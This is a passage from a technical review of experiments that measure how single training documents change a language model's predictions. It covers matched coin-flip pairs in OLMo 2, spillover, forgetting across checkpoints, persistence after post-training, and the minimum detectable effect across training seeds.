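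| Data | Control run | Treated run | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inserted | −2.61 | −2.56 | +0.05 |
| Displaced | −2.57 | −2.60 | −0.03 |
| Withheld | −2.61 | −2.60 | +0.01 |

The withheld data confirms a shift of 0.01, so the effect is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 for the inserted data and 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04 for the displaced data.

If the effects are equal, comparing inserted data with displaced data gives a more precise estimate than comparing it with withheld data, because the difference contains the effect twice instead of once. Suppose each set has 1,000 documents and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.03 nats per token within each set. The standard error of the effect is then about 0.0013 with withheld data and about 0.0007 with displaced data. Reaching the same precision with withheld data would require four times as many documents in each set. Scoring the displaced data requires no extra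 training, since the control run has already trained on it.

The two sets also match in timing, because the control run trained on the removed data at the same steps and learning rate as the treated run trained on the inserted data. Comparing documents from different parts of a run would mix the effect of training on them with the effect of when the training happened.

### When the shift is unequal

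The calculation assumes that the shift is the same for both sets. If it isn't, half the difference between the gaps becomes

average effect + ½ [shift(inserted) − shift(displaced)]

This is a serious problem when the inserted data comes from a different source from the removed data. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the shift was 0.042 nats per token for arXiv papers, 0.011 for Wikipedia pages and 0.007 for posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Suppose a team inserts arXiv papers with a true effect of 0.023 and displaces web text with the same effect but a shift of 0.007. The gaps are +0.065 and −0.016, and half the difference is about 0.041, nearly twice the true effect. Inserting more papers doesn't remove the error, because the two shifts stay unequal.

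Withheld papers from the same source as the inserted ones solve this, since both groups should have the same shift on average. Displaced data can replace the withheld papers only if the team drew the inserted and displaced data from one pool. For example, Bordt and Pawelczyk swapped whole batches from the same shuffled corpus, so the displaced batches would make a reasonable comparison group.

Checkpoints can partly test whether the shifts are equal. Before the run reaches a given slot, neither model has trained on its text for that slot, so the inserted and displaced texts should have the same gap. If the gaps differ, the shifts are already unequal. Banaei and colleagues' data passed the equivalent test for inserted and withheld documents. At the last checkpoint before insertion, the average difference was within 0.0011 nats per token of zero, compared with a final effect of 0.022. Even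 if the data pass, the shifts could still diverge later, when the treated run has trained on more of the inserted data.

### When the assignment is not random

Random assignment makes it reasonable to expect equal effects as well as equal shifts. The simplest method is to flip a coin for each document in a pool, with heads going into the control run and tails into the treated run, so that each run serves as the other's control. This design estimates a quantity commonly called *counterfactual memorization*, which is a text's expected log-probability under models that trained on it minus its expected log-probability under models that did not. *TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy and memorization, notes that one such pair of models gives an unbiased estimate when each text has an even chance of inclusion. The errors average out over many repetitions, but the estimate from one pair can be far off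 for a single text, so some researchers average over many models.

Teams often choose which documents to remove for a reason, so the assignment is not random. Suppose a team removes every page that mentions a particular fact and inserts random web pages. The removed pages may be longer, more repetitive or easier to memorize than the inserted ones. The sum of the two effects is still correct if the shifts are equal, but half that sum is no longer the effect for either set.

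Choosing which documents to remove based on how well the control model predicts them is worse. If the best-predicted documents are removed, some will have been chosen because this particular model happens to predict them unusually well. Another model would usually score lower on those documents even if it had also trained on them, so the gap between the two models exaggerates the effect of training.

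A document can also end up in two sets at once. After their run, Banaei and colleagues found that 49 test documents shared substantial passages with the displaced text. These documents belonged to a side experiment on edited Wikipedia pages, and the displaced text included some of the original pages. The control model had therefore trained on text related to documents that were supposed to be new to it or equally familiar to both models. The overlap affected inserted and withheld documents alike, so it seems to have added noise rather than bias, but they could have avoided it by searching for shared passages before training.

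A smaller problem is that when an inserted document doesn't fill its last slot, both runs train on the original text left there. A team should score only the tokens it removed, with the same preceding context the control run had during training. Otherwise it underestimates the effect on the displaced data.

### Does the behaviour survive?

Researchers can also use displaced data to test a claim about where a behaviour comes from. If a model recites a passage, the obvious explanation is that it memorized the passage from its training data. To test this, they can remove the passage, repeat the training and see whether the new model still recites it.

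Bordt and Pawelczyk did this with a sample of 1,000 passages that the control model had memorized. To find memorized passages, they gave the control model at step 90,000 the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. Then they replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy of a sampled passage with unused text from the same distribution. The treated model never trained on an exact copy of any of these passages, yet it completed 74.4% of them word for word.

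Many of the passages were boilerplate, such as the notice at the top of a source-code file that gives a copyright year and the terms of the Apache software licence, or a genealogy website's advertisement with a surname filled in. Removing the 1,000 passages meant replacing about 1.1 billion tokens, or roughly 270,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens. That is about 270 sequences per passage, so these texts appear very often on the web.

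Text that has hundreds of exact copies probably has many near-duplicates too. A licence notice with a different year differs from the original by only a token or two, but a search for exact copies misses it. The treated model can learn the standard wording from such variants and, when the prompt supplies the year, continue with the usual terms. Similarly, a model trained on the genealogy advertisement with other surnames can complete it with this one. Because of this interference between documents, deleting a passage removes much less information than you would expect from the number of deleted tokens.

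Near-duplicates may not be the whole explanation. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes memorizing a string from learning the language well enough to produce it. A model that never trained on a list of the months could still complete one from other text about the calendar. The paper therefore proposes a stricter measure, *contextual memorization*, which counts only improvement beyond the best the model could do on the string without training on it.

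The two measures give different scores when training repeats the same data. A model trained without the string first gets better at predicting it, as it learns the language, and then worse, as it starts to memorize other strings. Suppose its loss on the string falls to 2.0 and then rises to 2.4, while a model trained with the string ends at 1.5. The ordinary measure compares the two losses at the end of training and gives a memorization score of 0.9. The stricter measure uses the low point of 2.0 and gives 0.5, because it leaves out the 0.4 rise in the first model's loss.

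Bordt and Pawelczyk's result is a problem for tests that treat a model's ability to produce a text as proof that it was trained on that text. A widely used definition calls a passage *extractable* if the model completes it exactly when given the beginning. As Lesci and colleagues point out, using this as a measure of memorization assumes that the model would have failed without training on the passage. That is reasonable for a long and unusual text, but less so for a short or predictable one. For these 1,000 passages, the success rate without exact copies was 74.4%, rather than the zero this assumption implies.

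The three-quarters figure doesn't extend to all apparent memorization. Bordt and Pawelczyk selected passages that the control model could already complete, and much of the text was boilerplate, so the figure is a poor guide to novels or medical records. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues found a rate of about 40%. The model may also still have had a source for the text. If slightly altered copies of a publisher's article remain in the corpus, the publisher would have good reason to say that the model learned the article from them.

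The experiment also shows less about how much the exact copies contributed. Removing them accounts for at most 26 or so percentage points of the drop in completions, and probably less, because Bordt and Pawelczyk selected 1,000 passages that the control model completed at step 90,000. The control model completed fewer of them at other checkpoints, as expected when passages are chosen by performance at a single checkpoint. However, exact completion is a coarse outcome. A model may give a passage a much lower probability and still rank each correct token first, so the removal could have had effects that this test missed.

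A fuller experiment would remove text in stages. The first treated run would remove only exact copies, the second would also remove copies that differ by a few words, and the third would remove paraphrases as well. If the model stops completing a passage at the second stage, its completion depended on near-duplicates. If it still completes the passage after the third, it probably relies on more general knowledge of the language. Each stage replaces more data, so the team would also need to control for the amount replaced, such as with a run that replaces the same amount of unrelated text.

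## Matched documents assigned by coin flip in OLMo 2

Withheld data is most useful when chance alone decides which documents go into training. Banaei and colleagues arranged this for 7,814 pairs of documents in OLMo 2 1B's mid-training stage. They wanted to know how much a single pass over a document changes the model, and whether the change is large enough for an outsider to tell that the model trained on that document (membership inference).

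The inserted documents made up 0.135% of the stage's tokens. The control was AI2's run with seed 42. AI2's code repository, *OLMo*, lists the last checkpoint of that run as the final OLMo 2 1B. But the default download matched none of AI2's three mid-training runs, so Banaei and colleagues loaded the control by its checkpoint name.

### Making the pairs

Most of the documents were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. To check that the model had not already trained on them, the team searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for shared passages of 40 words or more. They replaced 156 candidates that overlapped. The search may have missed shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases.

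The researchers grouped the documents from each source by length and sorted each group by how well the model predicted each document before mid-training. They then paired adjacent documents and flipped a coin for each pair.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once: 1,982 pairs of full arXiv papers, 250 of shortened papers, 1,600 of Wikipedia pages and 1,000 of StackExchange posts. The remaining pairs were used for other tests, such as repeated copies and edited versions of pages the model had already learned. A further 7,053 documents from the same sources were unpaired and appeared in neither run.

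### The within-pair estimator

For a single document d, Banaei and colleagues call the gap in average log-probability per token between the treated and control models its gain, τ(d). Their estimator subtracts the withheld partner's gain from the inserted document's gain and averages over the N pairs:

τ̂ = (1/N) Σ [τ(inserted) − τ(withheld)]

The coin flip makes the estimate correct on average even when two partners are badly matched. For example, with invented numbers, paper A would gain 0.07 nats per token if inserted and 0.05 if withheld, so the effect of including it is 0.02. Paper B would gain 0.04 if inserted and 0.01 if withheld, an effect of 0.03. If the coin puts A into training, the estimate is 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.06. If it puts B in, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01. Both estimates are poor, but they average 0.025, the same as the average of the two effects. Better matching would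 bring the two possible estimates closer together, reducing the noise.

This argument assumes that inserting one partner doesn't affect the other in particular. Exactly one partner is always in training, so if the presence of either one raised the other's score by 0.002, the estimate would be 0.002 too low on average, and this error could not be detected from the data. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) shows that this bias does not shrink as the number of pairs grows, unless interference between partners is rare. The paper considers it a likely problem when partners live in the same household, and less of a problem when they are paired on generic background characteristics. Length and difficulty are generic in this sense, so two paired papers are unlikely to be about the same narrow subject.

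Interference from the other inserted documents changes the estimand. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) distinguishes effects that hold every other unit's treatment fixed from effects that average over how an experiment allocates treatment. The OLMo 2 estimate is of the second kind, because it measures the effect of including a document when thousands of others, many from the same source, are also inserted. A paper inserted alone might have a larger effect, because the model would not have learned the same vocabulary from the other papers, or it might have a smaller one. Banaei and colleagues say that they estimated the effect of a joint intervention, not of a single document in isolation.

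### The sign-flip test

If inclusion made no difference to any document's score, the coin would affect only the sign of each pair's difference, by deciding which partner's gain the team subtracts from the other's. A pair with a difference of +0.03 could just as easily have given −0.03. A program can therefore simulate the averages that chance alone would produce by keeping the size of every pair's difference, giving each one a random sign, computing the average, and repeating this many times.

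Banaei and colleagues drew 100,000 sets of signs, and none gave an average as large as the real one. The standard deviation of the random averages has a simple formula, where dᵢ is the difference for pair i:

√(Σ dᵢ²) / N

The real differences have a mean of 0.0221 and a standard deviation of 0.0309, so the formula gives about 0.00055. The observed mean is 40 times that.

The test remains valid if all arXiv papers become more predictable, because both documents in a pair shift together and the sign of their difference is still random. One document from each pair is inserted whatever the coin flips, so the amount of arXiv text hardly depends on the outcomes.

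However, the hypothesis being tested is that inclusion affects no document at all, whereas researchers usually care whether the average effect is zero. The average could be zero because some documents gain and others lose. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, prove that in matched pairs the test is also valid for a zero average effect when the outcome is yes or no. Log-probabilities are not yes-or-no outcomes, so this proof does not cover them, and the paper gives an example with other outcomes where the test rejects too often.

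The spread between pairs is better evidence about the average. Dividing 0.0309 by the square root of 4,832 gives a standard error of about 0.0004. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) proves that this method overstates the uncertainty, if anything, when effects differ between pairs. That proof assumes no interference, and Sävje and colleagues warn that interference can make the usual standard errors too small. The estimate here is about 50 standard errors from zero, so the standard error would have to be far too small for an average of zero to be plausible.

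### What one pass leaves behind

An effect of 0.0221 nats per token means that the model gives the document's tokens probabilities about 2.2% higher on geometric average. The change is small but consistent, since the inserted document had the larger gain in about 4,127 pairs (85.4%). If inclusion had no effect, the expected number would be 2,416, with a standard deviation of about 35.

The size of the effect probably depends on the model. Banaei and colleagues studied a single model with a billion parameters, and Lesci and colleagues found stronger and longer-lasting effects in the larger Pythia models.

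The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the gain separates inserted from withheld documents. It is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted document has a higher gain than a randomly chosen withheld one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The gain has an AUC of 0.767. This is lower than 85.4% because the AUC compares documents from different pairs, which may come from different sources, so the shift common to a source no longer cancels.

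An AUC of 0.767 is far too low for accusing a company of training on a particular document. A threshold that flags 1% of withheld documents flags only 3.8% of inserted ones. That is 186 of the 4,832 inserted documents, alongside 48 false alarms. In practice, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged documents, because most documents that somebody might test were never in the training data. If a model trained on 200 out of 100,000 documents, this threshold would flag about 8 of the 200 and about 998 of the others.

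With a separate threshold for each source, the test catches 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The average effect is nearly the same for both, but arXiv papers are harder to detect because their gains vary more. Among papers with at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rises from 0.587 for the first 16 tokens to 0.726 for the first 4,096, and the rest of the paper adds almost nothing to it. By then, most of the remaining noise comes from differences between papers, which more text from the same paper can't average away.

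Averaging over several documents does reduce that noise. The mean difference is 0.71 standard deviations, so for an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of pairs needed is about

((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

or 13 pairs. Here 1.645 is the cutoff for the 5% level and 0.842 is the extra margin for 80% power. Banaei and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from their data, and the test succeeded in 81% of draws. A publisher with a few dozen works could therefore have a strong case where the author of one article has almost none, provided that the publisher has comparable works that the company certainly didn't train on.

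The researchers chose the plain gain as their measure before the experiment. The separate thresholds, the calculation for collections and most of the later analyses were exploratory, so their exact figures deserve less confidence than the main effect.

### Spillover onto documents outside both runs

The withheld documents also became more predictable, and for arXiv papers this spillover was larger than the effect of inclusion. The table gives the results in nats per token for documents inserted once.

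| Source | Gain of withheld documents | Effect of inclusion | Total gain of inserted documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| arXiv papers | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.065 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| StackExchange posts | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.032 |

Without withheld partners, a researcher would have only the last column, which overstates the effect of inclusion by a factor of 2.8 for arXiv papers and 1.3 for StackExchange posts. In that column, the effect appears twice as strong for arXiv papers as for StackExchange posts, but it is actually slightly stronger for the posts.

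Testing more documents makes this mistake more convincing, because a systematic shift doesn't average out. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers that neither model had trained on with withheld StackExchange posts. More than 99.9% of the time, the test falsely indicated that the model had trained on the papers.

The likely cause is the inserted text itself. About 90% of it came from arXiv, and a model that trains on thousands of papers gets better at predicting papers. But the amount of text doesn't fully explain the gains. Edited Wikipedia pages had more inserted tokens than ordinary ones, yet withheld edited pages gained less than withheld ordinary pages. Banaei and colleagues therefore make no claim about how spillover grows with the amount inserted.

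Differences in hardware and software could also explain part of the spillover, but not the within-pair effect, since they affect inserted and withheld documents alike. AI2 trained the control on 256 graphics processors, while the treated run used 16, with different code for computing attention and the loss. AI2's runs with seeds 42 and 42069 are some evidence against this explanation. They used different data orders and different numbers of processors, but on text outside both runs they differed by only 0.0001 nats per token on average. However, both used AI2's software settings. Rerunning the original data on the machines that trained the treated model would settle the question, but it would require a second training run.

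The spillover estimates also come from a single treated run. The coin flips provide thousands of separate comparisons for the effect of inclusion, but the shift in arXiv papers happened only once. Measuring it on more papers can't show how much it would vary across runs with different inserted documents.

### Pairs that failed a placebo test

The control model trained on neither partner, so its scores should not separate inserted documents from withheld ones. But in 278 pairs, they separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, purely because of a difference in format. The team had extracted the inserted papers' text from LaTeX source, while the withheld partners' text came from PDFs.

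Banaei and colleagues excluded these pairs from the main results and then scored both partners in the same format. The control model's AUC fell to 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF text, about what guessing would give. Training on the LaTeX version of a paper also had an effect on the PDF version, but it was only about 35% as large. This estimate is rough (95% interval 10% to 53%), but it suggests that a test on a differently formatted copy could miss much of the effect of training.

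A smaller problem came from a filter in the training software that ignores sequences in which a short string repeats many times. Because of it, two inserted documents had no effect on the weights. The team kept them in the analysis. Removing documents because of something that happened after the coin flip can make the two groups differ, and two documents have little effect on the average.

### When the exact control is unavailable

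Outsiders usually don't have a copy of the same model trained without the documents being studied. Banaei and colleagues used the same pairs to test methods that don't need such a copy.

Many membership tests use only the model under suspicion. The simplest measures how well the model predicts the document. Others focus on the document's least predictable tokens or compare the model's prediction score with how far the text can be compressed. Their AUCs ranged from 0.517 to 0.566. These scores mostly reflect how difficult a text is, and the matched documents were equally difficult by design. Including a document did change the model's predictions in this experiment, so a negative result from such a test is poor evidence that a company left a document out.

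Comparing the treated model with the published checkpoint from just before mid-training raised the AUC to 0.603. The checkpoint is a weak control because it predates the whole stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (OLMo Team, 2025) reports that that stage's data mixture significantly improves results on many benchmarks, so the two models differ by far more than the inserted documents. With this control, a test on a collection would need 87 pairs instead of 13.

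AI2's run with seed 42069 worked almost as well as the exact control. The estimated effect was again 0.0221, the AUC was 0.745, and a collection test would need 14 pairs. A document's score varied between the two seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats per token, which accounts for about 12% of the variance in the within-pair differences. A control with a different data order is therefore good enough for estimating an average effect. But that run used exactly the same data mixture, which somebody investigating a closed model would have to guess.

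### Repetition and forgetting

The treated run included some arXiv papers more than once, with the copies spread over the stage. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | Effect per copy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.328 | 0.021 |
| 32 | 0.726 | 0.023 |

A fitted curve gives an exponent of 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 1.04, so the effect is roughly proportional to the number of copies. This has to break down eventually, because a log-probability can't rise above zero, but there was no sign of it by 32 copies. Putting four copies within 1% of the stage gave an effect of 0.076, about the same as spreading them out.

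Repetition makes individual papers much easier to detect. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These percentages are imprecise because each level from 2 to 16 copies had about 100 pairs, so one or two withheld papers determined the threshold.

Much of a document's effect fades as training continues, which the average effect in the finished model doesn't show. Banaei and colleagues scored every document at 24 checkpoints and followed the within-pair effect over time. It stayed near zero until the run reached the document, jumped, and then decayed. It fell to 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The true losses are larger because the first checkpoint came about 495 steps after the document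 on average, and some of the effect had already faded by then.

Documents inserted before step 4,000 had a peak effect of 0.084, of which 21% remained at the end of the stage. Documents inserted after step 20,000 had a peak effect of only 0.022, because the learning rate was already low, but 82% of it remained. Both groups therefore ended with an effect of about 0.018. A researcher with only the final model could easily conclude that it forgets nothing, since the earliest and latest documents have about the same effect.

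The cancellation isn't exact, because over the first 90% of the stage, the final effect rises by 0.00036 nats per token for every 1,000 steps later that a document is placed. Over 20,000 steps, that adds up to about 0.007, or a third of the average effect. The Pythia results suggest that the cancellation also depends on the learning-rate schedule.

### After post-training

After mid-training, companies usually turn a model into an assistant before releasing it, so Banaei and colleagues put both models through AI2's full recipe for doing this, with identical data, order and seeds. The recipe consists of fine-tuning on example conversations, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following.

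| Stage | Effect (nats per token) | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| After mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.767 |
| After fine-tuning on conversations | 0.0155 | 0.731 |
| After preference training | 0.0199 | 0.708 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.697 |

By the end of post-training, 89% of the average effect remained, but the trace was less stable by other measures. The average effect fell and then partly recovered, while the AUC kept falling because the differences between pairs became more spread out. The AUC's advantage over guessing dropped by about a quarter. The effects for individual pairs before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32, so the documents with the clearest traces at the end were often different from those at the start. StackExchange posts lost most of their unusual detectability, with their AUC falling from 0.962 to 0.745.

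The outcome is always how well a model predicts a document's raw text. Even the finished assistants received the documents as plain text, outside the chat format. A gain of 0.02 nats per token could come from slightly better predictions of a paper's phrasing, so an assistant with that gain might still be unable to answer any question about the paper's findings.

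## When to measure, and how small an effect can be detected

A model can learn a passage from one exposure and forget it before training ends, so a study's result depends on which checkpoint it uses. The result also depends on how many documents or runs the study compares, because repeated training runs differ even on the same data, and this variation can hide a small effect.

### One row in one batch

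Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, followed the effect of a single row of text through a whole pretraining run. They trained 32 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each run had 9,536 steps, with 256 rows of 1,024 tokens per batch. For each of eight seeds, they trained one control model and three treated models. Each treated model's training data differed from the control's in one row at step 200, when the learning rate had just reached its peak.

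The inserted row was a fixed text except for a 194-token passage in the middle, which had three versions. One told the true story of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour in 1964. Another described Gizmo Harrington, an invented session pianist for the Beatles, and the third was random keyboard characters. Nicol's full name appeared four times in the training corpus, and Harrington's never appeared. Speck and Shepard wrote the two stories so that they changed the batch's gradient by almost exactly the same amount.

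For each seed, all four models had identical weights at step 199 and the computation after that was deterministic, so the inserted row caused every later difference between a treated model and its control. But the whole row differed, including the text around the passage. To isolate the passage's effect, Speck and Shepard compared the two story models with each other, checking whether each predicted its own story better than the other did.

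Fifty steps after the swap, the advantage was 0.044 nats per token for the Nicol story and 0.039 for the Harrington story, and it had the same sign in all eight seeds. At the end of training, the differences were −0.009 and +0.010, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Comparing each treated model with its control would have been misleading. At the final step, the largest difference from a control was 0.052 nats per token, for a model scored on the story it had not trained on. Speck and Shepard attribute this difference to a drift that the treated runs share.

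What we can conclude from the final result depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that an experiment has a good chance (usually 80%) of detecting. At the final step, this minimum was 0.025 nats per token for the Harrington story and 0.079 for the Nicol story. If an effect of 0.039 had lasted for Harrington, the experiment would probably have detected it, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.044 for Nicol.

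The reported figures imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.009 to 0.028 for Harrington and −0.067 to 0.048 for Nicol. So there is good evidence that the Harrington effect shrank, but the Nicol effect could have stayed the same size. Neither interval rules out a lasting effect of 0.022, the average that Banaei and colleagues found in OLMo 2.

### Weights that move while the passage fades

The distance between the treated and control weights grew as the effect on the passage shrank. Speck and Shepard compared this distance with the distance between two control models with different seeds. It was 0.4% of that distance fifty steps after the swap, 41% about halfway through training and 44% at the end. The random characters moved the weights about as far as the stories did. Weight distance is a poor measure of what a model learned from a text because almost any small change early in training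 seems to move the weights far.

Speck and Shepard's preregistered main outcome was the loss barrier. They mixed the weights of two models in 21 proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and measured each mixture's loss on held-out text. The barrier is the largest amount by which the mixtures' loss departs from a straight line between the losses of the two original models. A low barrier suggests that the models have found much the same solution.

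| Comparison at the end of training | Weight distance | Loss barrier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Treated model and its control | 235 | 0.148 |
| Two controls with different seeds | 533 | 4.93 |
| First as a share of second | 44% | 3.0% |

The registered test compared the barriers for the two stories. The barriers differed by 0.007, which is below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032. Loss on held-out text differed by 0.0004, also below its minimum detectable effect of 0.0013.

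The two percentages in the table aren't strictly comparable. Two networks can do the same computation with their internal units in a different order. This inflates the weight distance between seeds, so the 44% is a lower bound. The barrier between seeds is also close to its ceiling. The loss peaked at about 8.1 nats, while guessing uniformly among GPT-2's tokens would give 10.8.

This is the most direct measurement so far of what one training example does, but it covers one tiny model, one corpus, one insertion step and one pair of stories. Speck and Shepard registered the comparison as true against false and relabelled it as attested against fabricated after they knew the result, without changing the measure or the test. The design can't separate the two interpretations, because the true story is also the one whose subject appears in the corpus. They also added the measurement of the passage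 itself after finding no effect on the registered outcome, so the early learning is an exploratory finding, although the agreement of all eight seeds makes it hard to dismiss.

### How quickly a batch fades

The effects of larger swaps also fade. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced nine whole batches in the training data of OLMo 2 1B and tracked the loss on the inserted text, which the control model never trained on. The loss on an inserted batch fell sharply at the step that used it, reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, and then rose towards the control model's level.

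They suspect momentum causes the delay. At a common setting, the running total of gradients keeps 90% of its value at each step, so a batch makes about 65% of its total contribution within 10 steps and 93% within 25. A checkpoint saved immediately after the swap would miss part of the effect, and one saved a thousand steps later would miss the peak.

The general disturbance from a swap follows a different time course. In Speck and Shepard's runs, the treated and control models' losses on each training batch differed by about 0.00007 nats ten steps after the swap. The difference grew to about 0.01 nats by step 300, then fell to about 0.0015 by the end.

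Bordt and Pawelczyk describe the loss as returning to the level of a model that never trained on the batch, whereas Banaei and colleagues found that about a fifth of the peak effect remained for documents inserted early in mid-training. Different learning-rate schedules could explain this, because mid-training lowers the learning rate from the start, so later training overwrites less of a document's effect. The measurements also differ in sensitivity. Bordt and Pawelczyk plotted the loss of individual batches and reported no test for a small remaining effect, so they could have missed one of 0.02 nats per token.

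### Where in a schedule data lasts

If the effect of data depends on when training uses it, some positions in a run should be better than others. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, proposed a simple way to find them. They take the finished model and compute its loss on every batch it trained on, in the original order:

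R(t) = L(Bₜ; θ_T)

Here Bₜ is the batch at step t and θ_T is the final weights. In practice, this training re-evaluation curve has a dip at the batches the model retains best. The batches are random draws from the same data, so the curve would be flat if the model retained them all equally well.

To test whether the dip is also the best place for useful data, they trained sets of ten 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each. Every model in a set received the same 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mixture, but in a different tenth of the run. With all three learning-rate schedules they tried, the model that received the mixture where the curve was lowest had the lowest loss on held-out text from that mixture.

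Developers often save their best data for the end of training, which is sometimes a mistake. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the best position for the data was before the drop. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the curve reached its lowest point shortly before the end and then rose. Bergsma and colleagues use this to explain why, in Meta's Llama 3, training on school mathematics problems at the end helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. The larger model's final phase had only about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero.

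The position of the dip depends largely on weight decay. With AdamW, the usual optimizer, the final weights are a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update i has the weight

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of weight decay. A high learning rate gives an update more weight, and each later step shrinks it a little.

This shrinkage can't explain most of the forgetting in Speck and Shepard's experiment. With their settings, about 73% of the update from step 200 was still present in the final weights. A more likely explanation is that the rest of the weights changed so much that the old update no longer helped the model predict the passage. Bergsma and colleagues allow for this by predicting the shape of the curve as

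1 − √c × fᵐ

where c is the update's weight, f is the fraction of training completed and m is a fitted exponent. A large m means that early updates lose almost all their value. After they fitted the rule for m on 111-million-parameter models, the predicted shapes had a correlation of about 0.98 with the real ones for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters.

A team planning a swap can compute the curve from a finished control run without further training. If the team inserts the documents where the curve is high and finds no effect, the same documents might still have had a measurable effect at the dip. Banaei and colleagues spread the documents over the run, which instead estimates the average effect across positions. The curve is less useful for comparing runs with different optimizer settings, because its absolute height only weakly predicts which setting benefits most from the data.

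### Why two runs on the same data differ

Even an unmodified training run usually doesn't repeat exactly, because of rounding on parallel hardware. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers repeatedly with the same initial weights and data order. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 when they also changed the seed.

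Such tiny differences matter because training amplifies them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the initial weights led to a very different final model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares two larger sources of variation, the initial weights and the data order. For 300-million-parameter models, the standard deviation in loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Independent sources would have combined to about 0.0105. These are rough estimates, with five models per condition, but they suggest that either source alone produces most of the variation. Fixing one seed while the other varies therefore removes little noise.

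Software can force a fixed order of operations. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform, while the training system for DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic throughout. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that changing the type of processor can still change the trained model, because different processors divide the same calculation differently.

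If training is deterministic, the swap must have caused any difference between the two models. But the *content* of the inserted text may not be the reason, because training amplifies any small change. Random characters moved Speck and Shepard's models about as far from their controls as the stories did. With another seed, the same swap might raise a benchmark score instead of lowering it.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) has the best public data on variation between seeds. It adds nine training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten seeds per size. Average accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but the models often disagreed about individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On four-choice questions with evenly spread answers, that means two models give the same answer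 about 62% of the time. If the treated and control runs have different seeds, a list of questions that only the treated model gets right is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a swap.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had spikes in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy, while the 40 smaller runs had no such outliers. If a fifth of runs failed this way, 36% of treated-control pairs with independent seeds would contain at least one failure. A team with only one pair could easily mistake a failure for an effect of the data.

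The new seeds also changed how the software packed documents into sequences. The same slot holds different text in each run, so a team that wants to repeat a swap across these models has to find the document in each run.

### The minimum detectable effect

Suppose a team trains n pairs of models, each pair with its own seed, and σ is the standard deviation across pairs of the difference between treated and control. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the minimum detectable effect is approximately

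(t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × σ / √n

The two t values come from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The first sets how far the average must be from zero to count as significant, and the second adds enough margin for a true effect to pass that threshold 80% of the time. For eight pairs, the detectable effect is (2.365 + 0.896)σ / √8, or about 1.15σ. An exact calculation gives slightly larger values, especially for very small samples. The last column converts the exact values to nats per token for the Harrington story at the final step, where σ was about 0.0215.

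| Pairs of runs | Approximate | Exact | Harrington story |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3.10σ | 3.26σ | 0.070 |
| 8 | 1.15σ | 1.16σ | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.66σ | 0.66σ | 0.014 |

Going from three pairs to eight reduces the smallest detectable effect by more than the square root of n alone would, because three pairs give a poor estimate of σ. One pair gives no estimate of σ, so the formula can't be used. For the Nicol story, where σ was about three times as large, detecting a lasting effect of 0.044 would have taken about 22 pairs.

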